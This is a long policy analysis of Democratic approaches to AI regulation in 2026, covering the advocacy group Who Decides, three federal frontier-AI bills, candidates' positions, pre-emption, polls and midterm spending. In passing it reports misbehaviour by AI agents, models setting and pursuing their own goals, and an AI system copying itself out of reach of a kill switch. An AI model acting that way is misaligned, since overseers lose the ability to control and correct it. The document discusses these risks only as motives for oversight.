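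Colin McGlynn, who advises the campaign group Demand Progress Action on AI policy, also dislikes this spending but reaches a different conclusion. "If I had my druthers, none of these PACs would exist," he said in The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* Since the Supreme Court is not about to allow limits on such spending, he prefers that some of the money support regulation. He was talking about Public First Action, and his argument is weaker for Who Decides. A super PAC attacked by a richer one can say it has to use the same methods, but Who Decides has chosen not to compete that way, so it has less excuse for the same secrecy.

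Voters may not care about the difference between the two camps. In *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president*, McHugh reports that Americans in Politico's polling do not notably distinguish Anthropic from other AI companies, and that more of them think Amodei is a Republican than a Democrat. An attack on "AI billionaires" would therefore probably work as well against Anthropic's shareholders as against OpenAI's, which is awkward for a group whose first poll pitted the public against Silicon Valley billionaires.

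McHugh's article points to another possible conflict. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First Action, is likely to run for president, and large AI safety donor groups are urging him to. Who Decides needs every Democratic contender to trust its questionnaires and forums. If its donors also funded Carson's campaign, the other candidates would have good reason to question its neutrality.

### What disclosure would settle

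No law stops a nonprofit from naming its donors. A useful list would name every donor above some threshold and give the amount, any conditions attached, and any job or large investment the donor has in an AI company. If most of the $10 million came from people with no stake in the industry, the charge of capture would be much weaker. If most of it came from Anthropic's employees and investors, that would not prove the charge, since people can disagree with the company they work for, but Who Decides would have to explain how it kept them from shaping its agenda.

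A donor list could also fail to show who originally gave the money. If it included Public First Action, readers would learn only that the money had passed through another group that does not name its donors.

Donors may have decent reasons for wanting privacy. Anthropic has been feuding with the White House, and someone with ties to the company might not want to draw attention by funding Democrats. But Bores is asking unions, parents' groups and churches to lend their reputations to Who Decides, and they would share the risk if an embarrassing donor's name came out in 2028. They can ask to see the donor list before they accept a grant, even if the public never sees it.

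## What could Democrats agree on, and where do they part?

Who Decides has not adopted any positions of its own, but its partners could borrow from many existing proposals. Most Democrats who have published detailed ideas on AI want someone outside the companies to check the most powerful models. They disagree more about whether development should stop in the meantime, who should own the companies and which harms to tackle first.

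### Bores's eight-point plan

Bores published a plan for Congress in February 2026, and most of its eight parts concern problems people already have with AI. According to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan*, the plan would require AI companies to verify users' ages, get parents' consent before children use their tools and meet safety requirements for chatbots. Congress would pass a national privacy law and set penalties for malicious deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Companies would report how AI was changing their workforces, and a tax on large AI firms would fund an "AI dividend" for the public.

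On data centres, Bores would make the private sector pay for electricity grid upgrades so that households' bills did not rise. Builders who paid for them and used renewable energy would face less red tape, according to *Bores' eight-point AI plan* (2026).

For frontier models, Bores proposed independent safety tests, mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents and common standards with American allies. Particle.news' *Bores Unveils Eight-Point National AI Plan in High-Profile NY-12 Race* also lists confidential disclosures to regulators and accountability for systems that cause demonstrable harm. Outside testers can find dangers that a company has reasons to overlook, such as a model that helps people make weapons. Incident reports then show regulators what the tests missed, and confidentiality lets a company tell officials about a weakness without revealing it to attackers.

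Press coverage of the plan mentions no licence for new models and no limit on the speed of development. By September Bores had gone further on speed. On the 3rd, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he and the lead sponsors of California's and Illinois's frontier AI laws wrote an open letter to the leading companies. In it they called recent misbehaviour by AI agents a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly, 2026). They asked the companies to agree among themselves on the pace of development and to let third parties verify the agreement, according to the California State Senate. Verification would let a company that slows down know whether its rivals have too. They said the agreement would make the companies act while governments caught up, but would not replace legislation.

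### What campaign groups demand

On 7 October 2026, four weeks before the midterms, the watchdog group Guardrails Action and its progressive allies sent candidates a letter threatening "active, mobilized opposition" to anyone who did not commit to safety regulation (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The same day, a super PAC with a similar name, Guardrails Alliance, began a campaign against AI-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Who Decides has so far talked about briefing and endorsing candidates, so one group could soon offer a politician help on AI while another threatens opposition.

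After the election, more than 50 groups, led by Demand Progress, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and The Tech Oversight Project, wrote to the party's leaders in Congress about who should chair the committees that handle AI. They said a chair must support binding rules over voluntary pledges, refuse to override stronger state laws, and take no money from tech super PACs (Bolden, *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*).

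Who Decides could probably get partners to agree on the first two conditions. The one on money is harder for Bores because, although the groups aimed it at Leading the Future, a strict reading would also rule out help from the Anthropic-funded network that supported him.

### The three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main federal proposals on frontier AI as they stood on 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who tests models and what happens if nobody objects to a model.

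Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, wrote the FRONTIER Act with the Republican Jay Obernolte and introduced it in July. That version would have made companies write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations licensed by a new under secretary of commerce. It would also have let the commerce secretary restrict a company's work if there was an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

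The July bill counts unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone has been hurt, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). New York dropped a similar rule when it weakened the RAISE Act.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not signed on to the new version. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, explains that independent evaluators would get embedded access to the largest AI companies, which would have to report near misses as well as incidents. If a company failed to deal with a catastrophic risk, the government could order specific corrections or pause the model. But the revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards, so models would not have to meet a common level of safety before release.

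Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. The Trump administration already does something similar without a law. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a few trusted partners at the government's request, then waited for permission to release it widely. Schiff's bill would give companies a legal process to follow, and a later president could not end the practice simply by no longer making such requests.

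The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before their release or internal use. Internal use matters because a company can use a new model for its own AI research months before the public sees it. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable if a model took unintended actions that harmed other people.

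The draft also covers the pace of AI development, which the other bills do not address directly. It would let CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or how much it puts into developing them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without people. They call SAFE the strongest of the three bills, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the government could do little beyond issuing emergency orders to halt.

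| | Bores's plan | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Independent testers | Independent evaluators | Independent evaluators | Government evaluators |
| Approval before release | – | No, but the government can pause a model | Yes, by licence | Federal standards, and the government can block release |
| Inspectors inside companies | – | Independent evaluators, at the largest companies | – | Government evaluators |
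| Liability | Accountability for demonstrable harm | – | – | For unintended actions against third parties |
| Limits on pace | – | – | – | Yes, on capabilities or inputs |
| Children | Age checks, parental consent, chatbot rules | – | – | – |
| Jobs | Reporting, training incentives, dividend | – | – | – |
| State laws | – | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive |

A dash means that press accounts of the proposal describe no such measure. The lower half of the table shows that Bores and the bills' sponsors chose different subjects. A parents' group or a union would find something for its members in his plan, but much less in the federal bills.

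### Where the 2028 hopefuls stand

In August, likely presidential candidates were avoiding Bernie Sanders's call to pause AI development (Otterbein and Thompson, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*, 2026). Coxon's resignation two weeks later made it harder for them to stay silent. The positions below come from The Big Picture's *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026), NBC Palm Springs' *Democrats Begin Shaping AI Policies Ahead of 2028 Presidential Race* (2026) and the Associated Press story on Boston 25 News.

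| Politician | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gavin Newsom, governor of California | Independent oversight and "kill switches"; wants Congress to adopt California's rules or treat them as a minimum |
| Josh Shapiro, governor of Pennsylvania | Federal rules with third-party oversight; may need to slow development until companies can establish safety |
| JB Pritzker, governor of Illinois | Immediate action by the industry and Washington |
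| Wes Moore, governor of Maryland | Protection for workers, children and people's likenesses; humans must stay in control |
| Pete Buttigieg, former transport secretary | Federal regulation like that of nuclear power and aviation; a kill switch |
| Mark Kelly, senator for Arizona | A tax on leading AI companies to pay for training and more generous unemployment benefits |
| Ruben Gallego, senator for Arizona | Public service jobs for displaced workers, with taxes on the tech industry to fund them |
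| Jon Ossoff, senator for Georgia | Inspectors in AI companies, defences against bioterrorism, an international treaty |
| Chris Murphy, senator for Connecticut | Regulation that lets research continue safely |
| Ro Khanna, congressman from California | A federal agency; criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models; co-sponsor of the Sanders–Casar ban |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, congresswoman from New York | Strict safety standards and public oversight; co-sponsor of the Sanders–Casar ban |

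Some of these are detailed proposals, and others are little more than statements of alarm. Pritzker's demand for action, for example, would fit nearly any bill. Kelly and Gallego have been most specific about jobs, and Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley, has been most specific about licensing.

### Pause first, or regulate as development continues?

On 23 September 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would indefinitely ban the development of AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most areas, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator was operating, with clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

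Supporters of a pause can cite researchers such as Coxon, who said, according to the Romanian news site DCNews, that developers do not know how to stop models from setting their own goals and lack safeguards to keep them from pursuing those goals. If so, testing may reveal a problem nobody can fix, while competition pushes each company to release its model anyway. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in its current form, companies could spend 18 months building more powerful models before most of the rules applied. Abdul El-Sayed, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, told a town hall in September that "we need to all hit pause" and that he wanted to halt frontier research.

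Mallory McMorrow, who ran against El-Sayed in the primary, called a moratorium "wholly irresponsible and unsophisticated given this is a global arms race". In Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* she argued for third-party or government reviews of models before release. An American pause would not bind Chinese companies, though Sanders also wants to work with China on AI safety, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI*. But those negotiations could take years, and his bill would stop American development at once.

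A pause that ends when a regulator is ready also gives a lot of power to whoever sets up the regulator. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by delaying the rules, while one who liked it could end the pause within weeks by approving weak rules. The sponsors could reduce this risk by writing the conditions for ending the pause into the bill, but they would have to define a safe model now.

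Shapiro and Newsom have mostly argued for oversight without a pause, but both have moved closer to Sanders. Shapiro now accepts that responsible policy could mean slowing development until safety can be established. Two years ago Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required outside evaluations and kill switches, but in September he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require both, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (2026). His advisory committee has since recommended letting officials limit the development of systems that could pose catastrophic risks.

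The disagreement is now largely about the burden of proof. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop development until a regulator allowed it to resume, while the SAFE AI Act or the California recommendations would let it continue until a regulator had grounds to intervene. The difference is big if the regulator is slow or short of staff, but much smaller if it is quick and willing to say no.

### Public ownership or private companies under stricter rules?

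Sanders also wants the public to own a share of the industry. In June 2026 he proposed a one-time 50% tax on the country's biggest AI companies, with the proceeds going into a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). He estimated it would raise $7 trillion for social programmes and a yearly dividend. The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s* reports that El-Sayed would go further by also giving the public control. Under his plan, frontier AI companies would become public benefit corporations, which must balance profit with the public interest, and the public would elect or appoint most of their directors. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta would have to sell their stakes in frontier AI companies.

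Sanders and El-Sayed argue that companies trained AI on everyone's writing and knowledge, so everyone should share in the proceeds. El-Sayed also makes a separate argument for control, which matters more for safety. A regulator sees a company's decisions from outside and often late, while a public director would take part in them.

Most other Democrats would leave the companies in private hands and tax them to help workers. Kelly's fund and Bores's dividend both work this way. McMorrow proposed a "token tax" on the amount of text and other data that companies' AI systems process, and payments from companies that automate jobs. These plans would be easier to pass and to reverse than a takeover of half an industry. They also avoid a conflict of interest. If millions of Americans received a yearly cheque from AI profits, the government would cut its own voters' income by halting a dangerous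 model.

This is a problem for Sanders in particular, because he wants both the fund and a pause. A 50% tax that raised $7 trillion would imply a tax base of about $14 trillion, and much of the value of AI companies depends on the growth investors expect. A pause would probably lower that value and shrink the fund. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may accept a smaller fund, but Sanders could not promise voters both the full $7 trillion and a long pause.

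Democrats could probably agree easily that AI companies should help pay for the disruption they cause. Agreement on ownership looks harder, and a partner in the common agenda that wanted ownership would have to campaign for it separately.

### Ban data centres, or set conditions?

Sanders supports a national moratorium on new data centres, and candidates in local races have drawn cheers for promising bans. Bores would let companies build if they covered their own costs. Shapiro has become more restrictive as opposition has grown in Pennsylvania.

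One advantage of banning data centres is that a town can enforce the ban without knowing how to evaluate a model. Companies' promises about electricity bills can also fail, and residents cannot easily remove a data centre once it is built. Unlike a local ban, a national moratorium would slow AI itself by limiting the computing power available to train and run models, which gives people who want a pause a second reason to support it.

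But a ban in one county may only move the data centre to the next, along with the tax revenue and construction jobs. If people object to higher bills, making the company pay for the grid addresses that more directly. McMorrow told Transformer about a construction worker who welcomed the work but did not want to build something that would be used for surveillance or to kill children abroad. Unions could face the same conflict, since some of their members build data centres and others fear losing their jobs to the AI models that run in them. Who Decides could lose partners it badly needs if the common agenda included a ban.

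Conditions on building data centres seem a more realistic minimum, particularly that households should not pay for the extra electricity supply. Candidates who want a moratorium could support that condition too, since it would apply to any data centre they failed to stop.

### Catastrophe, or jobs and children, first?

Few Democrats openly say that only one of these matters. The New Republic reports that Casar is a sponsor of the superintelligence ban and, with Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee, of a bill to prevent mass unemployment from AI. Jacobs also helped write the SAFE AI Act. But Congress has limited time and voters have limited attention, so it matters which one Democrats put first.

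The argument for putting catastrophic risk first is that some mistakes can't be corrected. A government can compensate workers or pass a child safety law late, although people suffer in the meantime, but it can't undo an engineered pandemic. And if AI systems soon begin to improve themselves, there may be little time to set limits. Even Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat endorsed by Leading the Future, names catastrophic risk as his priority in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

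Others would start with harms that people already experience. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress has cited chatbots that push minors towards suicide, deepfake pornography and AI systems that make decisions about people's health and jobs. The Congressional Labor Caucus (2026) argued in March that labour rights should be central to the party's AI policy, so that workers have a say in how employers use the technology. Ocasio-Cortez takes safety warnings seriously, but she told supporters that the biggest threat to humanity is "the tech oligarchs themselves", not robots.

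Her complaint has some merit, because talk of all-powerful AI can flatter the companies that sell it. But many of the measures she wants, including public oversight and strict standards, would also help prevent catastrophe. An inspector who can enter a company and demand its test results can check whether its AI endangers children and whether it could help someone make biological weapons. The two causes compete more for money and legislative time. The three federal bills focus almost entirely on severe risks, so Democrats who want help for displaced workers would have to pass a separate law.

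Moore has tried to avoid choosing. His framework for Maryland aims to protect people, put workers at the centre and keep children safe, and he has separately warned that humans must stay in control of increasingly autonomous AI. Who Decides is likely to take a similar position, given the mix of partners it wants.

### Lehane's "third way"

Some Democrats want lighter rules, and Leading the Future has helped several of them. The New Republic lists 14 candidates whom the network's Democratic arm, Think Big, supported in primaries, and nine more it endorsed without spending money. In April, The Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026) asked five House Democrats to reject the network's support: Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Jimmy Gomez, Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam.

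An endorsement doesn't reliably show what these members want, though. Liccardo supports third-party audits, and Subramanyam co-sponsored the July FRONTIER Act. Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would direct a federal standards institute to develop ways to identify and control AI agents. He still wants a government role, but he would rely more on technical guidance than Schiff, whose bill would require a licence.

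Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has tried to give this part of the party a broader argument. Lehane, once Al Gore's press secretary, sent a private memo to about six potential presidential candidates, some members of Congress and other political figures. According to DCNews, which relays Politico's report on the memo, he urged them to find a "third way" between people who would let AI develop without limits and those who would leave control to a self-appointed elite. He wrote that the candidate who found a persuasive one could define a new social contract, as Franklin Roosevelt did after 1932.

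Lehane warned Democrats in particular against opposing data centres. If the United States lost its lead in AI to China, he argued, a vote against data centres could become what the 2002 vote for the Iraq war was for an earlier generation of candidates. He also told them to think about taxes, children, the cost of living and how to keep people in charge of important decisions. In *2028*, a public essay dated 4 November, Lehane (2026) again compared the moment to 1932 and called AI the number one issue of the next presidential election.

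If powerful AI is coming anyway, Americans may be safer if it is built under American law, and a party that only wants to stop things will struggle to explain how people could benefit. That argument is serious, but the Iraq comparison is weaker. Many Democrats regretted their Iraq vote because they had accepted confident claims about a foreign threat. That could just as easily be a reason to question a company that cites China to defend its own building plans.

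The "third way" also depends on how Lehane defines the two extremes. Almost no Democrats oppose all limits on AI, and those who want a licensing system would have public officials run it, not a self-appointed elite. As DCNews describes it, the memo sets out questions and a philosophy but commits candidates to very little. A candidate could follow most of its advice and still support outside testing. The harder question would be whether the government may stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

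### Why pre-emption unites most of the party

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. Congress can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or it can bar states from making any rules of their own on a subject. AI companies have mostly argued for some version of the second, which is what people in this debate usually mean by pre-emption.

In 2025, Republicans tried to ban state AI laws for ten years through a large budget bill. The House passed the bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The White House then tried to add a ban to a defence bill. That November, Representative Doris Matsui circulated a letter opposing the move and defending existing state laws by name. As Matsui (2025) pointed out, Utah had already updated its AI rules to cover mental health chatbots, an example of how quickly a state can respond.

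The issue then divided Democrats for a while. On 4 June 2026 Trahan and Obernolte published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which LawAI, a legal research group, called "a comprehensive frontier AI safety bill". The draft would have barred states from regulating how companies develop models, and the ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and general privacy, consumer and civil rights laws would have remained in force. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data and replace the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

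Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supported the draft and later, in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, praised the FRONTIER Act for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". His side has a good practical case, because a company trains a model once and offers it everywhere. Conflicting state rules on training would be hard to follow, and a strict rule in one large state could bind the whole country without the other states' consent.

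Most organisations on the left opposed the draft. More than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU, asked Congress to reject it (Demand Progress, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). Check My Ads lists Guardrails Action among the signatories. The groups argued that only the states were enforcing any protection, and that they had deliberately kept their few laws consistent with one another. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' own AI commission, including Gottheimer and Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

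A Democrat endorsed by Leading the Future helped lead this commission, which shows how widely the party shares the objection to pre-emption. People can oppose pre-emption for different reasons and without agreeing on what a federal law should contain. A union may want to protect a state law on hiring software, while a parents' group may care about one on chatbots and Bores about the RAISE Act. Newsom and Pritzker have frontier AI laws in their own states to defend. Most Democrats also have little wish to let the Trump administration become the only regulator of AI.

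By December, Trahan had revised her bill to preserve stronger state laws, which the other two bills would also keep in place. But opposition to pre-emption partly depends on federal rules being weak. The Economic Policy Institute criticised the administration for not respecting states' authority but accepted that federal action was necessary. Public First Action opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", so it could accept a deal if the safeguards were good enough. Partners in Who Decides could therefore agree now that federal law should be a minimum, but in 2029 some of them might trade state powers for a strong national regulator.

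### Would a shared floor satisfy those who want a pause?

Outside testing has the widest support of any measure. It appears in Bores's plan and all three federal bills, and El-Sayed, McMorrow, Shapiro and Newsom's advisers want some version of it. They differ on whether government staff or independent organisations should do the testing. A common agenda could leave that open, as long as the companies did not choose their own testers.

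Support is nearly as wide for letting the government stop a dangerous model. Each federal bill and the California recommendations include this power. Bores's February plan apparently did not, but his original RAISE bill would have barred companies from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom and Buttigieg also want kill switches, and Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran have introduced a bill to require them. A kill switch is a useful backup, but it only helps if somebody notices the danger in time and the system has not copied itself elsewhere.

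The partners could fairly easily add incident reporting, a provision that keeps stronger state laws in force, and protection for children, which even Lehane's memo mentions. On jobs, they could agree that AI companies should help pay to retrain and support displaced workers, without choosing among Kelly's fund, McMorrow's token tax and Bores's dividend.

The agenda would need to include the power to block a model to mean much. Outside audits alone would barely distinguish Democrats from the Trump administration. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration's SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Many candidates could also endorse "independent testing" while disagreeing about whether a company may ignore the results.

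Sanders, Casar and El-Sayed would probably think even the stronger version does too little. It would let companies keep developing more powerful systems while the government hired its evaluators, and it would not ban superintelligence. They could still support it as a first step and keep asking for more. The risk for them is that a cautious candidate could sign the common agenda, claim to have dealt with AI and refuse to discuss a pause. That excuse would become more useful as more organisations endorsed the agenda.

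The SAFE AI Act offers a possible compromise. A regulator with the power to limit the growth of capabilities could impose something close to a pause if the evidence justified it, without Congress having to order one in advance. Bores's September letter also sought limits, but it asked companies to agree to them, while the bill would let the government compel them. A questionnaire could show how many candidates would accept this compromise by asking whether a company should have to wait for evaluators to finish with one model before it trains a stronger one. Shapiro's recent statements suggest that he might say yes, while Sanders would want the waiting to start now.

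## Do voters want AI regulated, and does it win elections?

Bores told Gioino that "80% of Americans want there to be more regulation on AI", and that this was true across parties. If he is right, supporting regulation should lose a candidate few votes, but it may not win many either, because people can want a rule without caring much about it, or care about it and still vote on something else. Polls have measured support for AI rules fairly well, and how much voters care about them less well. It is much harder to establish whether AI changed how people voted in the November 2026 midterms.

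### Where the 80% comes from

The most likely source is a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of American adults said the government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI then developed more slowly, as Hadas Gold (2025) reported for CNN in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. Agreeing that the government should "maintain" rules is weaker than wanting "more" of them, because people could agree if they thought the existing rules were fine or had no idea whether any existed.

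The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania came closer to testing what Bores said. In February and March 2026, it found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, which is 15 points short of 80%.

Other pollsters have found figures of about 80% by asking different questions. The table draws on Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) and on a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

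| Pollster | Date | Who answered | View | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Reported September 2025 | US adults | Government should maintain AI safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | US adults | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 65% |
| Fox News | 15–18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Rules should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation | 80% |
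| Fox News | 15–18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | AI regulation is extremely or very urgent | 77% |
| Poll for Who Decides | September 2026 | 1,502 registered voters | AI is moving too fast | About 50% |
| AP-NORC | Published October 2026 | US adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| AP-NORC | Published October 2026 | US adults | Keeping AI under human control is extremely or very important for the government | About 80% |

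Fox asked people to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation, and 80% chose protection while 19% chose innovation. Few people will say they'd rather not protect the public. When AP-NORC asked about each aim separately, about half of adults said promoting innovation was extremely or very important too. So many of Fox's 80% probably want both and would be open to an argument that a particular rule went too far.

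Wording matters most among Republicans. Between Annenberg's question and Fox's forced choice, support rises by six points among Democrats (from 77% to 83%), ten among independents (72% to 82%) and 24 among Republicans (53% to 77%). Fox's survey was also a few months later and covered only registered voters. But Annenberg's respondents were judging the government, and many Republicans may have been reluctant to criticise one led by Trump. Bores can fairly say that majorities in both parties want more done, but the Republican majority is narrow on the question closest to his claim.

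Voters agree even less on details that a common agenda would have to settle. In the Fox poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. When it came to who should have "a great deal" of responsibility for the issue, 54% of voters named the tech industry, 51% the federal government and 39% the states. The first two figures are too close to rank, given a margin of error of three points. Since voters give the companies about as much responsibility as the government, it isn't clear that they would support federal inspectors with the power to block a model.

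Among voters under 30, 69% called regulation urgent, compared with 84% of those over 65. But AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more worried than people over 60 about the speed of AI. Who Decides therefore can't assume that the people most worried about AI are the most eager for Congress to act on it.

### How much voters care

AI came last of 13 issues in Who Decides' own poll, but Navigator, a Democratic-aligned polling project, has found that the share of people naming AI as a priority rose from 7% to 21%. AI could gain this quickly and still trail most other issues if people could name several priorities. If everyone picked four issues from a list of 13, the average issue would get 31%, and one with 21% could easily be near the bottom.

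The exit polls in November seemed to show far more concern, but voters could rate as many issues as they liked. In NBC's results, 56% of voters called data centres either "crucial" (23%) or a "major" factor (33%) in their vote for Congress, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. About 90% rated the cost of living as crucial or major. When voters had to choose a single most important issue, they most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy, according to exit poll results published by CBS News (2026).

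The networks' figures also overlap, because Hindustan Times' *Five takeaways from democrats’ stunning midterm blowout* (2026) reports that the Associated Press and all the major television networks shared one poll of more than 79,000 registered voters. If NBC and CBS both announce that data centres mattered to over half of voters, they are reporting the same finding.

The finding is also about data centres, a different issue from the one Bores worked on in New York. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their views on data centres in their own words. Of the respondents, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. Someone worried about the local water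 supply may have no opinion on whether outsiders should test frontier models.

The two concerns are still connected. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that the roughly two-thirds of voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who expected it to help were more open to one. Who Decides therefore has a large audience that is already pessimistic about AI, but it would have to persuade them that model testing and incident reports can help.

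David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, was more excited. After the midterms, he told a party conference in Denver that "we're watching the birth of a new political issue", ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reported. This is plausible, and Navigator's trend supports it. But a new issue can take years to decide elections, and the first primary of 2028 is 14 months away.

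### Did AI help Democrats win Congress?

Democrats won control of the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026. They gained Senate seats in Texas, Kansas, Iowa, Ohio and North Carolina, according to WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026), and another in South Carolina. Chow argued in Time's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that opposition to data centres helped shape key races.

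The 56% of voters who called AI data centres a crucial or major factor chose Democrats by 65% to 33%. This doesn't prove that AI wins elections, because Democratic voters may have been more likely to say that data centres mattered to them.

Suppose 54% of voters had already chosen a Democrat and 46% a Republican, for reasons unrelated to AI. If two-thirds of the Democratic voters and 43% of the Republican voters then told a pollster that data centres were a major factor, the voters who said so would make up 56% of the electorate and about 65% of them would be Democratic, even though data centres had not changed any votes.

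Democrats had the advantage on every issue except immigration, according to Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, so the gap was not specific to AI. The main causes of the Democrats' win seem to have been inflation, Trump's war with Iran and the price of petrol. In its analysis of how Democrats won, CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump and did not mention AI. It also found that just over half of voters viewed the Democratic Party unfavourably.

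CBS found that most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area. They disagreed with their party's president on AI but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

The August survey has better evidence that data centres changed some votes. Opponents of data centres planned to vote Democratic for the House by 48% to 25%, and opposition was still associated with support for Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. But a single survey can't show which view came first. Trump praised data centres loudly all year, telling people who did not want one that they could live in "squalor", so some voters may have turned against data centres because they had already turned against Trump.

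Results from individual races are mixed. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown attacked the Republican senator Jon Husted over tax breaks for data centres and beat him. Republicans had worried about the issue for months, and their Senate campaign committee called data centres an "anchor" around Husted's neck. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott first promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", then promised to stop issuing permits for data centres, and still lost to Gina Hinojosa. Voters may not have believed him, or they may have had other reasons to vote him out.

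The best evidence that party mattered more than AI policy comes from the Republicans the AI networks funded. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a Fortune tally showing that most of those in close races lost, whichever network had backed them. If voters had mainly been punishing opponents of regulation, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better. Meanwhile, Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat backed by Leading the Future, held a hotly contested seat.

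Voters were much clearer when they could vote on data centres directly. They approved 40 of 41 ballot measures against them, including a ban on construction in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. That count is slightly too high, because the Kansas measure prohibited a type of battery storage. But measures passed in both Republican North Dakota and Democratic California, which fits the exit poll evidence that many people will vote against a data centre and for a Republican on the same day.

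My best reading of this would be modest on AI's behalf.

The issue of data centres probably helped Democrats in states such as Ohio, where their candidate made it central to the campaign, but the party would very likely have won the House without it.

### Where the AI money went

Leading the Future and Public First, the two big AI networks, spent most of their money before the general election began. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) used federal records to count $50.7 million of their spending in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million (42%) went to supporting or opposing Bores. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

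HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter, relays more of the figures Sledge published in The Intercept. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and held $34 million in cash. About 31% of that spending, or $2.3 million, went to competitive races. Public First had spent $1.1 million.

Leading the Future's general-election spending later reached about $10 million, still mostly in safe seats. The big exception was South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million there supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won.

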